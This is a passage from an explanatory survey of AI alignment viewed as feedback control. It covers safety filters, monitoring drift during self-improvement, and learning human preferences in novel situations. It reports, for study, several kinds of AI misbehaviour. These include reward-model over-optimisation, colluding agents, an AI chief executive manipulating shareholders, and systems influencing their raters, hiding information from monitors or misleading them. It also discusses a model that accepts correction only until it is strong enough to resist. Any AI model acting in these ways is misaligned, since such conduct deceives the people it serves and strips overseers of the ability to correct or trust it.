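| Actuator | Steering and brakes | Retraining, new instructions, limits on access, shutdown |
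| Disturbance | Wind and traffic | New tasks and technologies, changed wishes, the system's own learning |
| Delay | Reaction time | Latency |

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes preference training as a feedback-control loop in which the reward model regulates the policy. It concludes that the reward model's accuracy and coverage limit how good alignment can be, and that improving them would help alignment more than enlarging the policy. This fits the experiments in which training kept raising the reward model's scores while real performance fell, because the reward model, which acts as the loop's sensor, was measuring performance incorrectly.

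Sensors are also scarcer once a system is in use. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), tools for probing a model's internals and tests for deception suit development better than operation. During operation, sensors would mostly monitor the system's behaviour or surroundings. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists other ways sensing can fail, including measurements that are too coarse and indicators that lag behind events.

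Robots deal with delay by running several control loops at once. The controllers in their joints react within milliseconds, while higher-level planners take seconds or minutes. Retraining an AI system usually takes much longer, so stopping a bad action before it happens requires a faster loop.

### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action a system proposes and overrides only those that would make failure unavoidable. Engineers developed the idea for machines such as cars and aircraft, and *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) extends it to AI systems that interact with people.

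The filter is needed because an action can do no immediate harm and still make later harm unavoidable. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary queue, and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. When the queue is 110 metres away, the filter allows another second at full speed, since 80 metres will remain. After that, one more second at full speed would leave only 50 metres and make a crash certain, so the filter brakes and the car stops 5 metres short of the queue.

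The filter has three parts. A fallback policy, here full braking, is designed only to avoid failure. A monitor predicts whether the fallback would still work after the proposed action. An intervention scheme lets the action through if so, and otherwise substitutes a safe one.

When the system deals with a person, safety also depends on what the person does next. The monitor therefore assumes the worst behaviour within stated limits. In the ideal version, it computes

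$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{h}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\,\ell(z_t)$$

where z is the system's internal representation of the situation, π its policy, h the person's behaviour, and ℓ the distance from failure, which is negative once failure has occurred. V is the closest that things come to failure if the system does its best to prevent it and the person does the worst the limits allow. If V is at least zero, a way of staying safe still exists. In one example, a child asks an assistant for help with preparing food in a microwave. If the assistant says to use a bowl, the child might pick a metal one. The filter would change the advice to a microwave-safe bowl before the child got that far.

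Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the monitor accepts the starting situation and the person stays within the assumed limits, the filtered system never enters a state it classes as failure, whatever actions the rest of the system proposes. This is attractive for alignment because a policy that had learned the wrong rule would still be safe in this sense. A weak fallback policy only makes the filter intervene more often, but an inaccurate monitor breaks the guarantee. Since developers would have to learn the monitor from data, Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which would not rule out rare disasters.

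*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) built such a filter for language-model agents by training a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the outcomes of simulated actions. With this filter, the agent reached the goal safely in 77% of runs in a driving simulation. The rate was 85% with a filter that had direct access to the simulator's true state, and 40% with GPT-5 as the filter, using minimal reasoning and no special training. But the learned monitor was too optimistic, recognising only 56% of the actions from which its fallback policy could not recover.

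Another filter, which could only stop the agent, had the lowest failure rate because stopping ended the simulation before a crash. A real car at speed can still crash if the agent stops acting. Agents using this filter also reached the goal no more often than agents without a filter.

### Who defines failure

The guarantee covers only what someone has defined as failure. Pandya and colleagues also tested their filter on a shopping agent and defined the distance from failure as the budget minus the price of the cart. The filter brought seven of eight carts under the $50 budget. By that definition, a cart would count as safe even if the filter had met the budget by removing someone's medicine.

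Bajcsy and Fisac limit the task by separating people's values, which a system can trade against each other, from their critical needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin. Only the needs define failure, so there is less to learn than a whole utility function. They suggest four ways to learn it:

- Designers can write rules that apply to everyone.
- Developers can draw on the common sense in a model trained on web text. GPT-4, for example, recognised a metal bowl in a microwave as a hazard.
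- Users can state their own needs, such as avoiding a food they are allergic to.
- The system can infer needs from a person's behaviour, for instance when someone seems distressed by a topic.

All four are less reliable in situations far from the training data. Designers' rules cover only the dangers the designers thought of. A model's common sense about microwaves reflects decades of people using them, and it would have much less to draw on for a technology nobody has used. People can't state a need they haven't discovered, and the same behaviour can have many explanations. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that a chatbot may not detect the psychological harm it causes. Their theorem therefore applies to the failures the system infers, which may leave out real harms.

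Learning the definition from data brings back the problem with reward models. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025), a classifier trained on existing safety datasets determines which outputs count as harmful. It may not recognise a kind of harm missing from those datasets. Pandya and colleagues list their fixed safety specification as a limitation, along with the need for simulators that report outcomes reliably. By Shah's test, such a filter avoids failure in a closed loop, but its definition of failure is open-loop unless someone keeps updating it.

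### Feedback during self-improvement

A fixed definition is most likely to fail when the system itself keeps changing. In 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge applied control theory to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself or builds its successors, and each version may have slightly different values from the last.

Millidge argues that much alignment theory has been very pessimistic because it has assumed that developers must load exactly the right values before the process starts. He compares this to sending a rocket to Mars by aiming it perfectly at launch, which would fail because small disturbances in the atmosphere would grow into a miss of millions of kilometres. Real missions succeed because the spacecraft corrects its course on the way. Similarly, a model that starts with decent but imperfect values might stay acceptable if developers measured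 and corrected it after every round.

He expects that with this approach, the starting values won't have to be exact, and a rough understanding of how self-improvement changes values may be enough. Controllers can also be much simpler than the systems they control, as a thermostat is simpler than the flow of heat through a house. This matters because people and weaker AI systems would have to control a more capable system. Developers would need tests that detect most of the ways values could shift, and methods for correcting those shifts, such as retraining or directly altering a model's internal signals. Unlike rocket engineers, they could also pause the process until they have measured and corrected the system, which would reduce the delay in the numerical example to zero.

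A small experiment in *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) shows what such monitoring might look like. An open model, Qwen3-8B, worked on 189 tasks for up to 20 improvement cycles each. The researchers tracked drift with an index of how much the meaning, wording, structure and statistics of its outputs changed. Average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35, below an alarm threshold of 0.44. Quality rose by 18% on coding and 17% on mathematics, but only 4% on questions that test truthfulness.

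The truthfulness tasks also produced 170 violations of the researchers' rules, 91 of them fabrications. Separate checks caught these violations, but the average drift index for those tasks stayed below the threshold. The index measures change from the starting point, so it can't show whether the change, or the starting point itself, was good. The paper also reports conflicting convergence rates, 27.5% of tasks in one place and 91.5% in another.

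### The case for formal control theory

The position paper *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that alignment researchers should use the mathematics of control as well as the metaphor. Perrier writes that findings about particular models are hard to generalise and that researchers lack a common way to describe how safety measures at different levels interact. To address the second problem, he proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, which runs from physical hardware through training, behaviour and interpretability to interactions between AI systems and government policy. An example of interaction between layers is that bad training data can undermine a good output filter in the next layer up.

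Perrier illustrates the mathematics with a toy model of training:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^{\top} w_t + v_t$$

Here w is the list of the model's weights, u is the correction that training applies, y is a measured safety score, and ξ and v are random noise. The controller observes only y, so it estimates the weights with a Kalman filter, a standard method for inferring a hidden state from noisy measurements. It then removes a fixed share of the estimated deviation. Under these assumptions, this combination is provably optimal. With a single weight and equal penalties on squared deviations and squared corrections, the best share is 62%. The toy model has no delay, and by the limit given earlier, a delay of two steps would put that share exactly at the edge of instability.

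The proof also requires a known target score, a known linear relation between weights and score, and noise that follows a bell curve. As written, Perrier's control law pulls the weights towards zero, which is right only if one measures them from the target. The example shows how one could state an alignment problem in terms of control theory, but gives little reason to think the guarantee would hold for a real language model.

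Perrier anticipates the objection that such models are too complex. He replies that stochastic and robust control theory exist to handle uncertainty, and that approximate models can still give useful bounds. He also addresses the objection that systems exploit flaws in any formal objective, replying that this affects every method based on optimisation and that robust methods can plan for the worst case. But they consider only the possibilities that someone included in the analysis, which wouldn't include an unforeseen change in what people want.

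### When nobody can measure the target

Both proposals rely on a measure of how far the system is from where it should be. Suppose the sensor in the drift example reads 10 too low. With no delay and the same 50% correction, the error now settles at 12, while the sensor shows 2. Feedback has stopped the drift but does not correct the sensor's bias, and the readings are the same as they would be with an accurate sensor and an error of 2.

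Some of Millidge's critics are right that the hard part is finding a reliable measure of misalignment. They also argue that developers who had one could train directly against it and would have no use for control theory, but developers would still have to measure and correct again whenever the system or its circumstances changed. Millidge doesn't require precise actuators, only that a dial marked "left" turn the system left. A sensor could be similarly crude and still help. Annotators who prefer flattery to honest answers don't meet even this standard, because their feedback pushes the system the wrong way. In some new situations people don't know their own goal, a problem the next section discusses.

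### When change comes in jumps

Another objection is that control theory works best with small, continuous changes, while a self-improving system may change abruptly once it crosses some threshold of ability. A feedback loop can still correct the error after a jump. If the error in the drift example jumped to 100, the undelayed controller would bring it below 3 in seven steps. The danger is that the system could do harm during those steps, or that the sensors and actuators might no longer work after the jump.

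Han, Xiong and colleagues' *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) looked for sudden changes in agents that learn from a record of their own results. The researchers trained models to use a tool on mathematics problems, then gave them easy problems on which skipping the tool earned a higher reward. Over five rounds, one model's tool use on hard problems fell from 57% to 17%, and its accuracy on them fell from 59% to 45%. The figures look more like a steady decline, which a monitor could have caught, than the tipping point the researchers describe. They place the sharpest fall between the second and third rounds, but this model's largest drop came in the first.

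Their other experiment has a real threshold. Eight agents choose whether to collude. In one version, each colluder's capital grows by 20% if at least four collude and shrinks by 20% if fewer do. Training against collusion reduced it at first, from 77% to 36% with the better method, but it rose again over the rounds when success required only two or four colluders. When success required six or eight, early failures discouraged collusion. One extra colluder can turn a losing strategy into a winning one, so a monitor that tracked the average collusion rate might give little warning.

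These agents were already in a closed loop, but the feedback came from the environment's rewards, not from people. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) similarly suggests that some agents lose their safety training as they learn because repeated feedback on success strengthens their focus on the task until they neglect safety constraints. More feedback of that kind would make the problem worse.

### When the system acts on its controller

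Unlike wind, which can push a car off course but doesn't tamper with its cameras, an AI system might influence the people who rate it, hide information from its monitors or resist correction. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* includes among these factors both manipulated feedback and an AI that obeys commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals. A system that maximises its current estimate of what people want may have an incentive to disable the process that updates the estimate, as discussed in a later section.

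Control theory covers adversaries, but its guarantees depend on limits to what the adversary can do. The safety-filter theorem allows the task policy to propose anything, but it assumes that every proposal passes through the filter. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore call for a filter that unauthorised parties can't remove or alter. Their monitor also relies on the AI system's internal representation of the situation, so a system that misrepresented the situation internally could mislead the monitor.

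Feedback control also becomes harder when agents can rewrite parts of their own control system. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) describes five levels of agency, from fixed control laws to agents that design new control structures and objectives while running. Eslami and Yu find that more agency brings changing rules, abrupt switches and extra delays into the control loop. At the highest level, the agent can change the target as well as how close it is to the target.

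Millidge proposes starting with a model that is already fairly well aligned and accepts correction, since such a model should help to keep itself that way. The starting point then matters again, though it doesn't have to be as exact as it would for a rocket without steering. His critics object that the first model may already have the wrong goals and accept correction only because it is too weak to gain anything by resisting. Such a model would behave well through the early rounds and stop accepting correction once it became capable enough. Behavioural tests in those rounds might not distinguish it from a model with good values, so developers would need sensors that reveal why the model cooperates.

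## What it means to say what people would want in a situation no one has faced

Feedback can correct a system only towards some target. The target is easy to find when someone is arranging a meeting for Tuesday, because they can say what they want. In a situation no one has faced, "what people would want" can mean at least five different things, and these can give opposite answers.

### An AI chief executive and its teddy bears

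Stuart Armstrong, in *Beyond the human training distribution*, imagines an AI system that runs a company. Its developers trained it to maximise the share price, using examples of good and bad decisions by chief executives. It avoids obvious failures such as hacking the stock ticker, but it switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, to serve as assistants and companions. It hands out prototypes at the annual shareholders' meeting, having planned everything that happens next. The public reacts badly, the government bans further production, and the company closes for good. The shareholders now own the only such teddies in existence, which brings them status, and the teddies also turn out to be supportive listeners and excellent managers of their owners' social media accounts.

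Armstrong designed the case to be neither clearly ideal nor clearly disastrous, and he himself felt he needed more thought and information. One could try to estimate whether the teddies make up for a share price of zero, though it is an odd question. Few people have a settled view on the moral question of whether it is right to make them at all.

Armstrong concludes that people have a training distribution too, made up of the real and imagined situations about which they have firm or vague preferences. Outside it, they reason by analogy. The teddies resemble pets, servants and medical uses of human tissue, and a person's verdict may depend on which comparison comes to mind first. Armstrong argues that people still tend to reach "non-stupid" conclusions in such cases, and rarely decide, for example, that hacking the stock ticker is the moral thing to do. His evidence is informal, and he concedes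 that people sometimes extrapolate their values into something actively evil.

The comparison with machine learning is limited because there may be no right answer yet when people themselves face a strange situation. A reward model given a strange input may get the answer wrong, but there is usually a right answer, which is what people would say.

### Five readings

The immediate verdict is what people say when they hear a description of the situation. It is easy to collect, and most annotation collects something like it. Many people would probably hesitate about the teddies, as Armstrong did. They would probably approve more if the description began with lonely people finding a companion than if it began with brain tissue.

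The lived verdict is what people say after spending time in the situation. A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggests judging the teddies this way. The shareholders might well approve after a year, but their approval would be weak evidence that the plan was good, because they would have spent that year with flattering companions that also ran their social media accounts. It would also come too late to stop the plan.

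Considered judgement is the verdict a person would reach after enough time, information and reflection. Here it would depend on facts Armstrong says he lacks, such as whether the teddies are conscious and whether they can suffer. Even people who knew all the facts might disagree about whether it is acceptable to create a being that enjoys serving.

The idealised verdict comes from an improved version of the person. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and decides on box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to all of humanity. An AI would act on the wishes people would share "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

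Knowing where a diamond is hardly changes Fred. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and the question is how to program one. He would need years of education, and his conclusions might depend on how those years went. Yudkowsky therefore proposes three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person today. All three should weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Suppose people's distant future selves would probably hugely value cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. That may be a reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with them. By this rule, the AI would probably not make the teddies.

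A related idea is indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a process for working out a goal instead of stating the goal. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defines such a process, in which a hypothetical person thinks with the help of a computer and the AI pursues whatever she concludes. Christiano considered this the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences, but not an adequate solution. In a discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation*, a commenter objects that the AI might influence even a hypothetical person. If she reasons about what the AI will do, its choices could affect her conclusion without any physical contact, and it might get her to choose a goal that is easy to achieve.

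The last reading replaces people's preferences with the norms of a role. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone affected should negotiate those standards. The paper notes that much preference training already works this way, because developers ask annotators whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it. By ordinary standards, a chief executive should not steer a company into a ban without telling the shareholders, even if they end up happy. But role norms help much less in deciding whether companies may grow companions from brain tissue, because nobody has had to agree on norms for that.

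So the readings can conflict even when all the facts are known. If the teddies turn out not to be conscious and their owners love them, the lived verdict is in favour of the plan, and considered judgement may no longer count against making them. But the AI would still have violated the norms of its role by manipulating the shareholders.

### Whether there is a fact to learn

All five readings could fail if people have no preference about the situation until someone asks. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychologists' findings that questions partly create the preferences they are meant to measure. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the probabilities are identical. Their preferences also depend on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or price them. People often value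 an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

In a situation nobody has faced, most preferences are probably weak. Different ways of asking would then produce different answers, and no earlier preference would make one of them correct. Collecting more answers to the same wording would not solve this problem. The experiments mostly used familiar kinds of choice, so this conclusion goes beyond them, but the finding about weak preferences supports it.

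We can still learn something about what people would want in a situation no one has faced, because their existing values rule out many outcomes even when they don't narrow the options to one. For example, Fred doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest separating the stable part from the unstable part by modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, such as honesty or kindness, weighs these evaluations against each other as far as possible, and then acts. Someone could be sure that the AI's plan is dishonest and that the teddies comfort their owners, yet have no way to trade one off against the other. A system that recorded only "prefers" or "does not prefer" would miss this. A system that modelled the stages could apply the same standards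 to the new case and leave the trade-off open, though it would still need people to show what counts as honest or kind there.

### Settling unclear cases, or leaving them open

People also have preferences about how to settle unclear cases. One person might want to follow a religious teaching, while another would ask their family or wait a year. Many people would not want a system to act on the strangest answer that clever questioning could get out of them. A system could learn such preferences from ordinary life, where hard choices are common. Yudkowsky similarly asks that the extrapolation be done as people would wish.

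But people also form these higher-level preferences in a limited range of situations. "Ask my family" is a sensible rule for deciding whether to take a job, but it is less useful for deciding what the family will become. The rules can also conflict, and a further rule for choosing between them may be just as unclear.

Another reply is to keep options open until people have made up their minds. Yudkowsky proposes this wherever humanity's future depends on decisions it has not yet made. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI he proposes leaves the problem pending, calls a programmer or shuts down rather than guessing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that a good assistant helps a person facing a hard choice to make an informed decision, without pretending to know which option is best.

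Kanwal and Tran call a similar principle "empowerment under uncertainty". The less certain the system is about what a person wants, the more it should favour plans that preserve the person's control over what happens next. Researchers often measure this control by how much information a person's actions carry about the outcome. If four actions reliably lead to four different outcomes, the person has up to log₂ 4 = 2 bits of control. If the system makes two of them lead to the same outcome, at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits remain. The measure does not depend on how important the outcomes are, so a choice among four flavours of ice cream scores the same as a choice among four careers. To keep the options that matter, the system still needs some information about what people value.

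Waiting can also remove options. If the AI delays releasing a drug until people have formed a view of it, some patients may die in the meantime. And when a new technology has already spread, every available option may be unfamiliar, including doing nothing.

### What idealised judges need to have experienced

Shah's condition from the previous section, that idealised judges need experiences like those of real people, matters most in such cases. Reflection can organise what people already know, but some values come from experience. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people may change what they value for its own sake when they discover what they find pleasant, and may take up an art form to appreciate it. Judges who had never met a teddy might miss values that people gain this way.

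Yudkowsky similarly argues that the extrapolation should not model who someone would become by making decisions alone "in a padded cell", because real people develop by dealing with others.

Experience can mislead the judges as well as inform them. If they live with persuasive teddies, their verdict has the same weakness as the shareholders'. Somebody has to decide which experiences count as education and which as manipulation. Yudkowsky leaves some of this to the extrapolated people, who might decide that some social influences are not worth simulating. But that decision also depends on what they have experienced so far.

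### When the system changes what people want

An AI system can raise people's satisfaction by changing its behaviour to suit them or by changing them to suit its behaviour. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, treat a person's reward function as something that can change at each step. They write θ for the person's state of mind, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. Everyone can agree that the system should maximise a total such as

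$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where s is the situation, a the system's action and H the number of steps. But they still have to choose which θ scores each step.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, so he scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later showing at +100. If each showing counts as Bob scores it at the time, three showings total +100, and the best policy is to convert him. If only his original view counts, the system doesn't show him any. But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, under the same rule the system tries to keep him one, even if he later changes his mind.

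Acting on people's original view can also lead them to abandon it. Derek's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but if he became one he would dislike the life. A system that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would then score each step at −10.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose score counts and find a problem with each.

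| Rule | What it counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's view at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person's view at the end | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
| Initial | The person's view at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The views the person would have had if the system did nothing | Gives up on helping people improve on those views |
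| Constrained real-time | The view at each step, with no influence on how views develop | Often allows little beyond inaction |
| Myopic | The current view of the next step only | Limits ability and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged | One view that designers treat as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous benefit | All possible views, none of which may prefer inaction | Sometimes allows only inaction |

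They class coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged view. The lived verdict resembles the final view, which is why the teddies can win so easily.

The examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows how people's views will change. This assumption strengthens their negative result, because even perfect prediction would not settle whose view should count. The mathematics alone can't settle it either, because the numbers could be identical if the system were teaching Bob a subject he disliked at first and later loved, and many people would approve of that. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of which preferences should count.

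### Controlling the path of preferences

Kanwal and Tran take up this problem as one of control. The earlier examples of feedback control kept a system close to a target. In their approach, the person's changing preferences are part of what the designers try to control:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

Here x is the state of the world, θ the person's preferences, b their beliefs, a the system's action and m the way it presents information and asks questions. Designers would try to improve the person's wellbeing while limiting how the system changes them. Besides empowerment, Kanwal and Tran propose four limits:

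- The system should not create lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- The person should not look back on the path with too much regret.
- The system should not make the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate.
- The system should not shift a person's preferences too far or too fast, compared with a reference policy such as minimal intervention or a human tutor.

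Kanwal and Tran criticise Carroll and colleagues' requirement of unambiguous benefit because following it would often mean doing nothing. Doing nothing always meets the basic requirement, since it is never worse than itself, although Carroll and colleagues reject it when another policy is better by one view and worse by none. Kanwal and Tran also argue that doing nothing is a poor reference point if a person's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination.

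The limit on shifting preferences shows how hard it is to turn such ideas into mathematics. Let Δ_t be the distance at step t between the preferences expected with the system and those expected under the reference policy. Kanwal and Tran require

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t \le B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}$$

Suppose a system raises someone's interest in classical music from 0.2 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it stays there, while under the reference policy it would have stayed at 0.2. With monthly steps, the sum reaches 1.2 after a year and 12 after ten years, though their interest hasn't changed since the first month. A lasting change therefore eventually exceeds any fixed budget B, even if the person is glad of it. The second condition is meant to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap, so a sudden jump to 0.3 satisfies it as easily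 as a slow drift. Because Δ_t compares averages, it might show no shift for a system that was equally likely to push someone strongly towards a view or strongly away from it.

Designers could correct the speed limit by applying it to how much the gap changes from one step to the next. Kanwal and Tran describe the framework as a sketch and leave the distance measure, the budget and the reference policy open. They also acknowledge that setting the limits involves moral choices. Someone must therefore decide what makes a path acceptable before a closed loop can keep a person's preferences on it.

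### Predicting considered judgement

Whichever reading developers choose, they can't collect people's judgements on every decision. Considered judgements are especially hard to collect, since each one may take hours. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues wanted to train a model on many quick judgements and a smaller number of slow ones, and have it predict the slow ones. More than 800 people were given different amounts of time to make rough numerical estimates or judge whether political statements were true. The researchers concluded that their dataset had serious limitations and that a good test would need further work. Both tasks also had factual answers, so they tested reasoning more than values.

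Developers who test whether a model can predict people's considered judgements need to report accuracy separately for the cases where people changed their minds, because overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose people's quick verdicts match their considered ones in 900 of 1,000 cases. A model that copies the quick verdict is right 90% of the time and has learned nothing about reflection. Another model might get 855 of those 900 cases right, along with 65 of the 100 in which reflection changed the verdict. It has learned much more about considered judgement, but its overall accuracy is only 92%.

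Language models made a more direct approach possible, because they are trained on a great deal of human argument about values. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote that even strong models struggled to reproduce people's judgements on sufficiently nuanced moral questions. They cite studies from 2022 and 2023, which are weak evidence about current models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest combining such models with formal systems of moral reasoning, which would start from judgements people have made and derive sets of consistent arguments. Developers could then train the model on these arguments. This might help with questions far from past experience, but consistency alone would not show which set people would accept.

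Developers can check a model's predictions of people's considered judgement by giving those people time and information and then asking them. They can't check predictions about an idealised person this way, because there is no such person to ask. They can test shorter steps, such as whether Fred changes his mind once he learns where the diamond is, but success on these is limited evidence that the model can predict what Fred would want after he has had years of education and become a different person.

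## Asking about hypothetical situations before deployment

Developers can ask living people about situations that haven't happened yet, which they can't do with an idealised person. For example, before the owner left, the house-sitter could have asked what to do if an urgent letter came. The owner could have answered in a few seconds, even though no such letter existed. A question like this, about a constructed situation that has not occurred, is a hypothetical query. Hypothetical queries let developers collect people's verdicts on unusual situations before mistakes can do harm.

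Ordinary active learning also involves choosing questions, but only about situations that have occurred. From 100,000 unlabelled emails, a learner might select the 200 it is least certain about for people to label. If two rules give the same result for all 100,000, no selection can show which rule people want, and someone has to invent an email for which the results differ.

In the earlier example, the reward was wa + (1 − w)b, where a meant solving the user's problem and b meant pleasing the user, and the training data gave no information about w. Developers could invent a user with a hopeless business plan and ask 100 annotators to choose between an honest explanation and praise. If 70 chose the explanation, the Bradley–Terry estimate of w would be about 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to the upper limit of 1.

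### The trolley example

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with the trolley problem from moral philosophy. A train conductor can stay on the current track or divert to another, and there may be people on either. A consequentialist rule minimises the number of people harmed, while a deontological rule, in this example, forbids diverting the train towards anyone.

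| People on current track | People on other track | Consequentialist rule | Deontological rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Divert | Divert |
| 0 | 5 | Stay | Stay |
| 1 | 5 | Stay | Stay |
| 5 | 1 | Divert | Stay |

Suppose that in all the training data, either one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it. The two rules then agree on every example. They disagree only when the current track has more people and the other track isn't empty. This hardly ever happens, but a single answer about such a case is enough to choose between them.

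In practice, there are more candidate rules. For instance, someone might divert the train to save five people but not to save two. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve a list of equally likely rules, so narrowing a thousand candidates to one takes at least ten answers. Ten questions is still very few, provided there is a way to find the right ones.

### How ReQueST finds its questions

Reddy and colleagues' algorithm, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), searches for such questions automatically:

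1. It learns a model of the world. An agent acts at random in the training environment, and a network learns which starting situations are likely and what each action leads to.
2. It uses this model to construct a trajectory, a sequence of situations and actions, that would be informative to ask about.
3. A person labels each step of the trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Several reward models retrain on all the labels so far. The algorithm returns to constructing queries until the person is satisfied with what the reward models have learned.
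5. Developers deploy an agent that plans with the world model and chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward.

The predicted reward of a step is the average of the rewards for the three labels, weighted by their probabilities. In one test, a good step was worth 1, a neutral one 0 and an unsafe one −10. A step with a 15% chance of being good and a 5% chance of being unsafe therefore scored 0.15 − 0.5 = −0.35, so the agent would avoid it.

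ReQueST has four ways of choosing a query. The last column of the table shows where each kind of query ended up in a simple navigation task, in which an agent has to reach a goal and avoid a trap.

| The query maximises | Purpose | Queries in the navigation task |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the reward models | To get labels that will change their predictions | The edges of the goal and the trap |
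| Predicted reward | To find behaviour the models overrate | Beyond the goal at first, later inside it |
| Predicted harm (lowest reward) | To collect examples of unsafe situations | Inside the trap |
| Distance from earlier queries | To cover whatever is left | The corners of the map |

Reward models can be uncertain without disagreeing. If two models both give a 50% chance that a step is unsafe, their disagreement is zero. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, they disagree strongly, and two rules probably conflict on that step, as in the trolley case.

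Queries with high predicted reward can reveal the over-optimisation described earlier before any agent acts on it. In the navigation task, the first demonstrations moved up and to the right until they reached the goal. The reward models extrapolated from these and predicted high reward for going even further, so the first such queries showed the agent in the far corner. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected the mistake.

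A search for informative trajectories can produce nonsense that no person could judge. ReQueST therefore adds a term for realism and looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here J measures informativeness in one of the four ways, and p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the world model. A trajectory ten times less likely than another has to score 2.3λ higher on J to be chosen. With λ = 0, realism doesn't count, while a large λ keeps the queries close to ordinary situations. In the experiments, the best λ was zero for navigation and an intermediate value for images of handwritten digits. In a car-racing game, where odd images were hard to interpret, making the trajectories follow the world model strictly worked best.

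### Results with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues used programs in place of people that labelled every step correctly. In the navigation task, the agent started near the goal during training but on the far side of the trap during testing. The comparison methods could get labels only for places visited in training, so their agents never learned about the trap and failed 75% of the time. ReQueST recognised all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered one.

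The set-up made this easier than it sounds, because the situations in both tests were new to the reward model but not to the world model. In the navigation test, which the researchers call a sanity check, they wrote the rules of movement into the world model by hand. Each query was a single jump from the start to any point on the map, with λ = 0, so queries could include the trap even though no real step could reach it. In the digit test, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4, but the image generator had been trained on all ten.

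In tests without distribution shift, ReQueST did no better than the other methods on these two tasks and sometimes did worse. In the racing game, it did better even without a shift, mostly because the other methods rarely drove off the road and so collected few examples of unsafe driving.

### Real people and a three-dimensional world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The agent's task was to collect three apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the platform, and a network learned to generate video of what would happen after any series of actions. Contractors then spent 10 hours drawing 700 reward sketches, which are curves showing how well the agent was doing at each moment of a short clip. The first 500 clips showed random actions,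 and the other 200 showed the behavior that the reward model rated highest or lowest at the time.

Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts than standard reinforcement learning. The standard agent fell off more than 900 times even in the best case, while the only falls during ReQueST's training were slips by contractors as they explored. But the ReQueST agent collected only two apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three.

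In another version, the environment sent the agent a reward that depended on the distance between two blocks. The standard agent learned to push the blocks apart and largely ignored the apples. ReQueST's reward came from the sketches, so moving the blocks did not increase it. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task.

Rahtz and colleagues also removed every trajectory containing an unsafe state from the world model's training data, and the agent was about as safe as before. This is encouraging because the world model didn't need examples of the accident. The agent probably stayed safe because the contractors gave low scores to approaching the edge. But some dangers have no gradual approach. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its gripper.

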